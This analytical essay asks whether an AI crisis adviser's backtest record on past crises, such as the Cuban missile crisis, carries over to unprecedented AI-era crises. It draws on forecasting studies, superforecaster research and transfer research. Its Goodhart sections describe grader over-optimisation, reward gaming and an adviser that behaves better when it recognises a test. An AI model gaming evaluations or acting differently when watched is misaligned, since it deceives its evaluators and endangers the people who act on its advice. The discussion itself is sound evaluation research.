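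The 2022 results came from one family of models, and it was unclear whether the separate grader caused the over-optimisation. Some later methods train the chatbot directly on people's preferences, without a separate grader. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation with these methods too, and a formula of the kind Gao and colleagues had used for training fitted it well. Correcting for the models' tendency to give long answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

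Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They trained graders on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large AI model in place of people, and measured the highest true quality reached with each grader before over-optimisation set in. The gain in quality grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the gain by only about 40 percent.

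Aouad and colleagues observe that the whole process behaves like choosing among independent draws from a normal distribution with noisy feedback. That is almost the same as the best-of-1,000 calculation, so the calculation's assumptions are less artificial than they look, at least for chatbot answers. Read loosely, their theory also suggests that the number of candidates worth choosing from should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons used to build the grader. A developer with only a few dozen expert judgements therefore has good reason not to search through thousands of versions.

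Nobody has measured such a curve for crisis advice, and a developer can't infer from the chatbot studies where the peak would be. The peak would probably come early, because expert judgements about crises are scarce.

### Learning what the graders like

Historians have generally praised Kennedy's restraint in 1962 and the private bargain over the missiles in Turkey. Advisers that understand opponents well may often recommend similar steps, so if an adviser hasn't been tuned to historical tests, such advice might be a fair sign that it understands opponents. But a developer could train an adviser to recommend whatever historians later praised. The adviser can learn to do this without learning anything about opponents, because it only needs to use a measured tone and suggest a private offer and a way out for the other side.

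Tuning an adviser to historical tests can raise its scores without improving its advice, a problem known as causal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains students in test-taking, which raises their scores but makes the scores a worse measure of what they know. Using crises the adviser hasn't memorized doesn't prevent this, because it can still learn what graders generally prefer. If they prefer private offers, it would recommend one even to a rival that was hours from completing a decisive AI system and had no reason to bargain.

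A project on forecasting offers some real examples. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a model to answer questions about news events, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and to state how confident it was. They tried three ways of rewarding it:

- When they rewarded only correct answers, the model had nothing to lose by overstating its confidence. Its calibration became so poor that it would have scored better by giving zero confidence to every answer.
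- When they rewarded only a score that combines accuracy and calibration, the model answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40 percent of the time. A correct guess at low confidence earned too little to be worth making.
- When they added the two rewards together, "Unknown" fell to about 4 percent, and the model did best overall.

The second failure would be easy to overlook in a strategic adviser, which would have an excellent calibration record but nothing to say about the hard questions. Another problem was that many questions in an earlier version of Chandak and colleagues' training data gave away their own answers. Training on those questions made the model worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the giveaway.

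The natural remedy is to score the reasoning as well as the outcome. A case from *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) shows why. The paper describes a model trained to research Polymarket questions using only material published before a cutoff date. One question, with a cutoff of 11 June, was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The model gave a 20 percent probability and no meeting took place, so it scored very well. But its notes show that it searched for Trump's 2024 campaign position and considered what he might do "if elected". A panel that saw only the 20 percent would have approved a forecast based on a picture of the situation that was nearly two years out of date.

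Some newer tests do grade the reasoning. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists one called WorldReasoner, which scores the outcome, the evidence and the quality of the reasoning. But *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that a model's written argument may be coherent and still may not be what led it to its conclusion. And if the developer trains the adviser on the reasoning grades, they become another target for it to optimize, so they are most useful as a check kept out of training.

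### Vendors with their own aims

A company that makes missiles might also sell an AI adviser, knowing that the government will buy whichever adviser has the highest backtest score. It could develop many versions, keep those that score well, and submit only the ones among them that lean towards missile strikes in situations the backtest doesn't cover. Even if high scores and a bias towards missile strikes are unrelated among advisers in general, they would then occur together among the advisers the government can choose from.

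This is adversarial Goodhart. Ordinary incentives can have a similar effect even when a company has no bad intent. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. A contract with a bonus for each extra point on the backtest similarly gives a company a reason to raise the score without improving the advice.

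The adviser itself could also exploit the measure. Gao and colleagues' results don't cover this because their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and they warned that the curve might not hold for models that could. Today's models are far more capable. An adviser that can recognise a backtest might be more careful during the test than afterwards.

Governments can make it harder for vendors to tune advisers to the test by choosing the cases and grading rules themselves, keeping them secret and running the test on their own computers. But any vendor can guess that the Cuban missile crisis will be in the test and prepare for it without knowing the exact questions. Obscure crises, such as a border dispute that few people outside the region remember, are harder to guess.

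*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category, and questions whether the regressional kind is what Goodhart's law was originally about. The difference between the regressional kind and the other three matters when choosing an adviser. If the only problem is regressional, meaning that luck inflated the top score, a government should still choose the top scorer but expect less of it than the score suggests. With the other three kinds, the top scorer may be worse than the runner-up, so lowering expectations isn't enough.

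### Evidence that tuning teaches something real

Several recent projects have trained models on past events and found that the models became better at forecasting later ones, so the problems above may not mean that governments should avoid tuned advisers.

Chandak and colleagues' study is the most thorough. They turned about 248,000 news articles into some 52,000 questions about events up to April 2025 and trained a small model (8 billion parameters) on them. They made their design choices using a separate set of 207 questions. They ran the main test only at the end, using 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, drawn from news outlets they hadn't used in training. The small model's probabilities were better than those of a model about fifteen times its size. Memorised cases or habits of particular newspapers can't easily explain the gain, since the test used later events and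 different outlets.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain. The team trained a model on predictions dated up to January 2025, then tested it on 293 later questions that people had written independently for the forecasting site Metaculus. They used the Brier score, which for yes-or-no questions is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. Training cut the model's score from 0.247 to 0.179 and halved its calibration error. The whole team works for Lightning Rod Labs, which develops this method, but they have published the model and its training data, so others can check the result.

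Other results are less impressive when compared with a forecaster that gives every outcome equal odds, or with betting market prices. The last row uses a different scale because most of its questions have several possible answers.

| Project | Model after tuning | Equal odds | Betting market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 0.190 | 0.25 | 0.151 |
| Afifi and colleagues | 0.254 | 0.25 | 0.189 |
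| Ye and colleagues | 0.749 | 0.771 | 0.498 |

Afifi and colleagues' model narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5 under the same conditions, but it did no better than answering 50 percent every time. The test was hard because they had deliberately picked questions on which the market was unsure. Training did reduce the model's calibration error by 31 percent, a real improvement in how well its stated confidence matched outcomes. But a forecaster that answers 50 percent every time is perfectly calibrated if half the events happen, and it would be no use to a president because it doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

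Ye and colleagues' model improved its score a great deal, from 0.924 to 0.749, but that only took it from worse than equal odds to slightly better. It also learned by copying a larger model's research on the training events, and afterwards it used its research tools more than twice as often as before. It probably learned, in part, to look things up. That is useful and quite likely to carry over to new situations, but it is weak evidence that a model can learn judgement from the outcomes of past events.

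### How far the gains reach

In each of these projects, the test events came soon after the training events. Ye and colleagues trained on events up to February 2026 and tested on events that began and ended between March and May. Turtel and colleagues' 2026 model predicted events days to weeks ahead, and Afifi and colleagues' model predicted them at most 90 days ahead. Governments, markets and courts worked in much the same way in both periods. In none of the projects did a break like August 1945 separate the training events from the test events.

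Chandak and colleagues found the broadest transfer across subjects. After training on news questions, their model was also better calibrated on three question sets that don't involve forecasting, covering short factual questions, graduate-level science and many academic subjects. So knowing how sure to be seems to be partly a general habit that a model can learn on one kind of question and use on another. This is encouraging for an adviser facing something new, but those questions have settled answers, and no opponent is trying to mislead anyone. Xu and colleagues still list calibration under changed conditions among the field's unsolved problems.

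The same training made the model's predictions about events as late as 2028 more consistent with one another, by 44 percent on one measure and 19 percent on another. Consistency is useful because it rules out some errors, such as giving war a 30 percent chance and nuclear war a 40 percent chance. But consistent predictions can still be wrong, and the outcomes won't be known for some time.

These projects also don't test whether better forecasting leads to better advice. Xu and colleagues cite a forecasting contest called M6, which showed that predicting well and making profitable decisions are different skills. Turtel and colleagues' 2025 model would have made $52 from one-share bets on 1,265 questions, compared with $39 for OpenAI's o1. But those bets were simulated using past prices, and they had no effect on the events, unlike a president's decisions.

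The results favour tuning on thousands of everyday forecasting questions rather than a few dozen famous crises. There are enough everyday questions to use each one only once, and training on them has improved forecasts of events that the model had not seen. The crises are too few to reuse without overfitting, so they are more useful as a test set that the developer hasn't used for tuning.

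## Which strategic skills plausibly carry over between eras?

To do well on the Cuban missile crisis, an adviser needs to know roughly how long Soviet crews took to ready a missile, why Khrushchev might not have believed an American threat, and how sure anyone could be about either. The missile timings were out of date within a few years. The logic of threats has lasted much longer, and the skill of judging how sure to be depends little on the weapons involved.

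The table sorts strategic skills by what they depend on. A base rate is how often events of a given kind happen.

| Kind of skill | Examples | Why it might carry over | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| General procedures | Calibration, breaking a question into parts, updating on new evidence, considering several explanations, seeing the opponent's view | The method doesn't depend on the subject | It needs inputs, such as base rates, which may be out of date |
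| Structural knowledge | How commitment, signalling and bargaining work | Opponents still have conflicting aims and hidden information | The same principle can support opposite advice when the facts change |
| Knowledge tied to an era | Weapons, institutions, tempo, base rates | Some of it changes slowly | It can go out of date without anyone noticing |

A backtest score reflects both skills that may carry over between eras and knowledge specific to one era. An adviser that knows Soviet doctrine in detail could score as well as one that weighs evidence well, but knowing Soviet doctrine would help less in a crisis involving advanced AI.

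### Does good judgement generalise?

If general procedures exist, superforecasters should have them. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term geopolitical questions. The label comes from four tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored, in which thousands of people answered questions such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. Each year, the organisers put the most accurate 2 percent into elite teams. Team members came from fields such as law, pharmacy and photography, and the questions ranged too widely for anyone to be an expert on all of them. They still beat American intelligence analysts by roughly 30 percent on the same questions.

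In *How generalizable is good judgment?* (2017), Mellers, Baker and colleagues tested whether superforecasters were also better at tasks unrelated to world events. They ran two online surveys, six months apart, and compared superforecasters with less accurate forecasters from the same tournaments and with undergraduates who had never made forecasts.

One problem was to estimate the chance that a woman who tests positive in breast cancer screening has the disease. In her age group, 1 percent of women have it. The test is positive for 80 percent of women with the disease and 9.6 percent of women without it. Out of 10,000 women, 80 have cancer and test positive, while about 950 test positive without having it, so the chance is 80 out of 1,030, or just under 8 percent.

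In an espionage game, players intercepted a message about a coming missile strike and had to work out whether the Red or the Blue team sent it. The message used a particular cipher and frequency. Players could steal two of four records, each showing how often one team used each cipher or each frequency. The useful choice was to steal both teams' cipher records or both teams' frequency records. Players choosing at random would do this a third of the time.

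| Percentage who chose correctly | Superforecasters | Other forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer problem | 40 | 18 | 11 |
| Similar problem about an HIV test | 78 | 49 | 44 |
| Picking the more informative of two medical tests | 77 | 63 | 54 |
| Declining a test that couldn't change the treatment | 71 | 63 | 38 |
| Espionage game | 41 | 36 | 32 |

Superforecasters did best or tied for best on every task. Being a superforecaster correlated with the combined score on all tasks at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. So in people, good forecasting and other kinds of good judgement tend to go together.

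It is less clear that anyone carried a skill from one setting to another. Superforecasters are more intelligent than the average forecaster, and they had worked in elite teams, while the comparison forecasters had worked alone and without training in probability. General ability may explain why the superforecasters did well at both forecasting and the surveys. Despite their lead, most of them got the cancer problem wrong, and their wrong answers were about as far off as everyone else's.

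The cancer problem also shows how a general procedure can fail. If 10 percent of women had the disease, the same arithmetic would give 48 percent instead of 8, so an adviser that applies the procedure correctly to an outdated base rate will still be wrong.

Most superforecasters made an error in the espionage game that an AI adviser could also make in a real crisis. If a satellite fails during a standoff, the adviser might conclude that an attack is likely because an attack would often produce that kind of failure, without considering how often satellites fail by accident. A government shouldn't assume that an adviser with an excellent forecasting record will avoid a similar error.

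None of these tasks involved predicting an opponent's decisions. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested that skill in *Role Thinking* (2011). They described nine conflicts and asked people to imagine themselves in each party's position and predict what the parties would decide. Naval postgraduate students were right 31 percent of the time and less experienced students 33 percent, compared with 28 percent for guessing. When groups of students acted out the roles and dealt with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60 percent of the time. It therefore seems hard to see an opponent's view by thought alone. An AI adviser could act out both sides hundreds of times, though its simulated opponents might share its blind spots.

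### Proven forecasters on the subject of AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament bears more directly on whether a good record carries over to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, according to the announcement of its report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025.

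The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
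| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplied together, the experts' probabilities for these four outcomes are about 65 times as large as the superforecasters'. That would count heavily against the superforecasters if the outcomes were independent, but all four depended on how quickly AI improved. A forecaster who was wrong about that would miss all of them, so the misses are closer to one large mistake than to four.

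Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, perhaps partly because superforecasters expected less change than experts in both climate technology and AI. This made them more accurate about hydrogen but less accurate about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Superforecasters also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, but by less than the experts did.

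Expecting things to stay mostly the same is usually sensible. Individual participants failed to beat simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. AI developers have built the same expectation into some of their forecasting systems. Metaculus, for example, instructs its own AI forecasters to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". Although that advice looks like a general procedure, it contains a base rate that could be wrong in an AI-shaped crisis, and the adviser would have no reason to notice the error until it had already missed something.

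In the tournament, accuracy on short-term questions also had close to zero correlation with participants' views of humanity's long-term risks. Pessimists and optimists had similar short-term records, so a leader couldn't use those records to choose between them. Nobody can score the long-term forecasts yet, so this result doesn't show that accurate short-term forecasters are bad at judging long-term risk. A real link would also have been hard to detect, because the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and 38 questions give only a rough measure of each person's skill.

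A superforecaster who underestimated AI in 2022 might still give good advice in a crisis over AI, since the 2022 forecasts were about how fast the technology would improve, not how a frightened government would respond to it. But a crisis adviser would often need to judge the technology too, for example to estimate how soon a rival will finish a system.

### Did experts do better, and did anyone learn?

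Knowing the subject has not reliably led to better forecasts. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a forecasting contest on AI benchmarks in 2021 and a second one for 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters underestimated progress in both, and that experts underestimated it even more. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters had underestimated progress more than experts did.

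More recent comparisons again favour the experts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that those of superforecasters and the general public lagged furthest behind. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. The experts also missed badly. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

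Todd chose which forecasts to examine, and had argued in 2025 that very capable AI might arrive by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports less dramatic results. In a survey about AI scores at the end of 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. Forecasts for several other tests were fairly close, though one for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low. These forecasts looked about a year ahead, while the tournament's looked up to three years ahead. Errors about a trend grow as forecasts look further ahead, so an adviser may be much better at predicting what AI can do next month than what it can do in three years.

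Todd's account of his forecasting mistakes is useful because he explains how he made them. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated the importance of small early gains in test scores. On the kind of curve these tests follow, a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. He says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards.

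Superforecasters have also changed their minds. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Over nine months, the average superforecaster's expectation rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the average expert's from 7.86 to 8.06, closing about half the gap between them.

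The same survey asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. Superforecasters' median answer was 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed in May, a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Updating on new evidence is probably the procedure that matters most when an era changes. These forecasters did update, but they took months and were still behind, and a crisis adviser may have only hours.

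### What carries over in bargaining

Knowledge of threats and bargains depends on features that most conflicts share. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that because war is costly, there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. He gave two main reasons why states might still fail to reach one: each side may have a reason to lie about things only it knows, such as its own strength, or one side may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep the deal.

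Suppose two states have a dispute worth 100 points, and each would lose 10 points in a war, whoever wins. State A has a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, so fighting is worth 60 points to A and 20 to state B. Both would prefer any deal that gives A between 60 and 80. But B is about to finish an AI system that will cut A's chance of winning to 30 percent. After that, fighting would be worth only 20 to A and 60 to B, so B could insist on a deal that gives A no more than 40. If B can't commit today to keeping such a deal, A attacks because it expects 60 points from fighting now and at most 40 from waiting, even though both states would be better off with a deal that bound B.

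The calculation would be the same if B were about to finish a missile base, because nothing in it is specific to AI. An adviser that had learned this reasoning from past crises would know to ask how much the balance of power is about to shift and what could make B's promise binding.

Signalling works in a similar way. Suppose leaders think there is a 50 percent chance that a rival has really stopped training a dangerous model. A rival that had stopped would let inspectors in with a probability of 80 percent, and one that was cheating with a probability of 10 percent. If the rival lets them in, the chance that it has stopped rises to 89 percent:

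0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

Suppose that a cheating rival can copy the model to another site before the inspectors arrive, and so lets them in 70 percent of the time. Letting them in then raises the estimate only to 53 percent. The principle that a signal is informative only if a cheat would be unlikely to send it still holds, as it did in 1962. But an adviser also has to know which signals are hard to fake, and software has changed which ones are.

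There is less evidence on whether this kind of knowledge carries over than on whether general procedures do. The history of deterrence theory gives some reason for caution, because it shows that a widely taught principle can be partly wrong. When researchers later compared the theory with real crises, they found that strategists had put too much weight on commitment.

The calculation above also treats each state as a single actor that can make promises, which may no longer be true. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) describes Eric Van den Steen's model of business strategy, in which people follow an announced plan more readily if the person announcing it controls the decisions. A president may not have that control over a private AI company, and an adviser that had learned about commitment from missile crises might not check whether the president does.

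### Why people find it hard to transfer skills

Far transfer is the use of a learned skill in a setting very unlike the one where it was learned. Psychologists disagreed for about a century over how often it happens. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (2002) that this was partly because researchers meant different things by "far". They proposed comparing the old and new settings on six points: the subject, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose, whether people work alone or together, and the form of the task, such as writing or speaking.

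A live crisis can differ greatly from a backtest in its subject, and also in its purpose, since a leader will act on the advice. But the form of the task may be almost identical, because in both cases the adviser reads a written briefing and writes a recommendation.

The evidence on people is mostly discouraging. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reviews studies of whether chess, music or memory training improves other abilities, such as school performance. People got better at tasks close to those they had practised. Gains in distant abilities were small and tended to disappear in better-designed studies, where the comparison group also did a new and engaging activity. Sala and Gobet argue that this is because expertise consists largely of recognising patterns specific to one field. For example, chess masters are much better than weaker players at reconstructing a real position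 after seeing it for a few seconds, but they lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random.

People can also know the right principle and not notice that it applies. In a 1980 experiment, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak told people a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road would destroy a large force, so he sends small groups along many roads at once. The experimenters then asked the same people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also damage healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10 percent of people find it without the story. About 30 percent found it after reading the story, and about 75 percent did after a hint that the story might help. Leaders who choose historical comparisons by surface resemblance may be making the same mistake.

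Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in expert judgement, while Gary Klein had studied people such as fire commanders whose quick decisions were often very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the person has had long practice with good feedback. They added that strong confidence is not a reliable sign that a judgement is sound. Mellers and colleagues list weather forecasters, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers as examples of people well calibrated in their own fields.

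Crises meet neither condition well, because they are rare and unlike one another, and leaders seldom learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently. By this standard, someone who has been through several crises has less reason to trust their intuition about the next one than a weather forecaster has to trust theirs about tomorrow's rain.

### Which of these limits apply to AI models?

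Kahneman and Klein's requirement of a regular environment applies to AI as much as to people, because no learner can extract a rule from past crises if nothing in them reliably predicts what will work in the next one. But an AI model can get more practice than a person. A person might live through five serious crises in a career, while a developer can train a model on tens of thousands of everyday forecasting questions with known answers. This training should improve calibration and updating more than judgment about when to use force, because no comparable set of answers exists for decisions about force.

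The findings on far transfer apply less directly to a large language model. Sala and Gobet studied people who practised one narrow activity, which is more like a program that only plays chess. A large language model has learned from writing on almost every subject, so fewer subjects are far from its training. There is also some evidence that skills can transfer, since training on news questions made one model better calibrated on science questions. But the weather model trained without any strong tropical cyclones failed on the strongest ones. How far these findings apply to an AI adviser probably depends on whether its training included something with the same causes as the new crisis.

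It should be easier to help an AI model notice a relevant precedent than to help a busy president notice one. A government can put the equivalent of Gick and Holyoak's hint into the adviser's instructions by telling it to look for past cases with the same structure and ignore the setting. The government can also ask for twenty comparisons instead of one, though the adviser could still rank them badly.

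Different kinds of good judgement tend to go together in people, so a person's success at forecasting gives some reason to expect good judgement elsewhere. AI models can be much more uneven, so their success in one area may be weaker evidence of skill in another. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had 34 models play a business simulation in which a battery company divides its investment between its existing products and an emerging technology. Models from late 2024 and early 2025 outperformed the average of 249 MBA students. Leading models from mid-2025, including GPT-5, did worse because they favoured the existing business at the expense of future growth.

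Those newer models were generally more capable, so general progress did not guarantee better strategy. This was only one simulation, MBA students are not experienced strategists, and developers have since released much stronger models. But the result is a reason not to assume that an AI adviser with excellent forecasts will also be good at deciding when to abandon an old approach.

### AI against professional forecasters

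AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as skilled people on short-term questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within the range of chance. They had led by 1.25 points in the spring and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

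Combining forecasts helps both people and machines up to a point. In the 2022 tournament, the median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals' forecasts. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 AI systems finished 12 points behind the professionals, far worse than the team of ten. A government that consults many AI advisers may therefore do better to choose a few good ones than to average them all.

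In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged that they were close, partly because models that could solve important open mathematics problems were clearly capable of original insight. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but contest results support his judgment. When he wrote in August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second.

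Metaculus includes questions about AI in its tournaments, but its analysis of the spring results divided the scores by question format, not by subject. The AI systems did relatively well on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though the samples were small. The scores don't show whether an AI forecaster is better at predicting AI than the superforecasters were in 2022.

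The questions in these contests also differ from those a leader would ask. Organisers write them so that everyone will agree on the answer, and most have an answer within months. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) argues that such clear-cut questions don't represent the messiness of real situations. Organisers could ask "Will the rival test its new system before 1 March?" but not "What is the rival trying to achieve?", even though the outcome of a crisis may depend on the answer to the second question.

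### Does AI do best where data are rich?

In his model, Gans assumes the common view that AI strategists excel where data is plentiful, while people keep the advantage in new or ambiguous situations. He calls this picture of AI a caricature and works out its implications without claiming that it is true. If it were true, a good backtest would be a particularly poor guide to a crisis involving advanced AI, because it would test the AI where it performs best.

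ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, comes close to checking the common view that AI forecasts best where data are rich. Its dataset questions come from regular series such as share prices and conflict records, while its market questions come from forecasting sites and often concern one-off events. The institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. By July, one system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. AI caught up first where data were rich, as expected on that view, but it took only about two more months to catch up on market questions.

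Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, mostly working alone, and the institute estimated how they would compare now. The institute acknowledges that this estimate grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment also argues that many market questions aren't really new. For example, climate data can largely answer whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. AI systems may also be copying prediction markets. When one older model could see market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

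These are good objections, even though the company has a commercial interest in them. Copying the market would be a serious weakness in a crisis with no market to copy, or one where prices reflected panic. But Good Judgment's best example of human superiority doesn't fit the common view either. The company cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only equalled the market on American interest-rate decisions, and says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on them. On the common view, AI should have had the advantage there, because interest rates have decades of data and heavily traded markets.

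Results from fields other than forecasting suggest that AI can handle novelty. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games with no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.78 percent in July 2026 to 100 percent in November. Open mathematics problems are also new by definition. In both cases, however, the model can check its progress, because a move in a game has a visible effect and a proof either works or doesn't. A president who orders a blockade may wait days to learn how the other side interpreted it, and can't start over.

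The claim that people handle new situations better than AI models has less support than its popularity suggests. The rapid improvement of AI was new to superforecasters in 2022, and they gave a 2.3 percent chance to a gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad that AI achieved within three years. Human planners also wrongly expected Vietnam to go the way Cuba had. New situations make judgement harder for both people and AI models, and the available comparisons don't establish which they harm more.

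## How much should a record on past crises count, and which tests would add to it?

An adviser that was right in 90 percent of past crises might have only a 55 percent chance of giving good advice in an unprecedented one. A simple formula shows how:

chance of good advice = t × p + (1 − t) × b

The adviser's chance of success in the new crisis is tp + (1 − t)b, where p is its success rate in the backtest, t is the probability that the record transfers, and b is its success rate if the record doesn't transfer. With p = 0.9, t = 0.3 and b = 0.4, that chance is 0.27 + 0.28 = 0.55.

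Raising p to 0.99 would take a developer a lot of work and add less than 0.03, while raising t to 0.6 would add 0.15. A government that already has a good backtest score can therefore learn more from evidence about t than from testing the adviser on more past crises.

This form of reasoning comes from *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), which considers a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found such a flaw in the safety argument for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven that had already been running for five years.

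### Where the formula misleads

Ord and colleagues designed their method for very small probabilities, where even a slight doubt about the argument can outweigh the estimate. The doubt about an adviser is much larger. At t = 0.3, the record probably doesn't transfer, so the answer depends heavily on b, which nobody can measure in advance. If b is between 0.2 and 0.6, the chance of good advice is between 0.41 and 0.69. The formula is enough to show that 90 percent is the wrong figure to rely on, but it is too rough to choose between two advisers at 0.52 and 0.58.

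It also treats p and t as separate, but tuning can raise one and lower the other. If a developer raises p to 0.99 by teaching the adviser what graders like, and t falls to 0.2 as a result, the chance of good advice drops from 0.55 to about 0.52.

A single number for t doesn't show why a record might fail to transfer. Ord and colleagues separate an argument's theory, its model of the particular case, and its calculations. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. An adviser could likewise understand bargaining but overlook that a private company might refuse its government's order. If the chances that its theory, model and calculations hold up in a new crisis are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9, then t is their product, about 0.3, and tests of the model would be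 the most useful.

Passing several different tests can provide more evidence than passing one. Suppose advisers whose records transfer pass a test 80 percent of the time, and other advisers pass it 40 percent of the time. A pass raises t, the probability that an adviser's record transfers, from 0.3 to 0.46. A pass on a second, independent test with the same pass rates raises it to 0.63. If the second test had the same weakness as the first, passing it would raise t by less.

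### Holding out a whole era

A developer could tune an adviser only on crises from before August 1945, then test it and an untuned copy on unseen crises from the same period and on nuclear crises. If tuning raised scores by ten points on the earlier crises and six on the nuclear ones, more than half of the gain would have carried over. That would be direct evidence that what an adviser learns from crises in one era can improve its advice in a later one.

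The weakness is that the underlying model was still trained on decades of writing about nuclear strategy. Instructing it to ignore that writing probably won't work. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a Chinese model with a historical cut-off, cites an argument by Underwood and colleagues that neither prompting nor further training removes a modern model's anachronisms. A cleaner test needs a model trained from scratch on old text.

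In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a language model trained on English text from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built another, TypewriterLM, and asked several such models about 1,744 historical events. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right year and some accurate information that wasn't in the question.

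| Model | Parameters | Text up to | Correct on events before the cut-off | Correct on events after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

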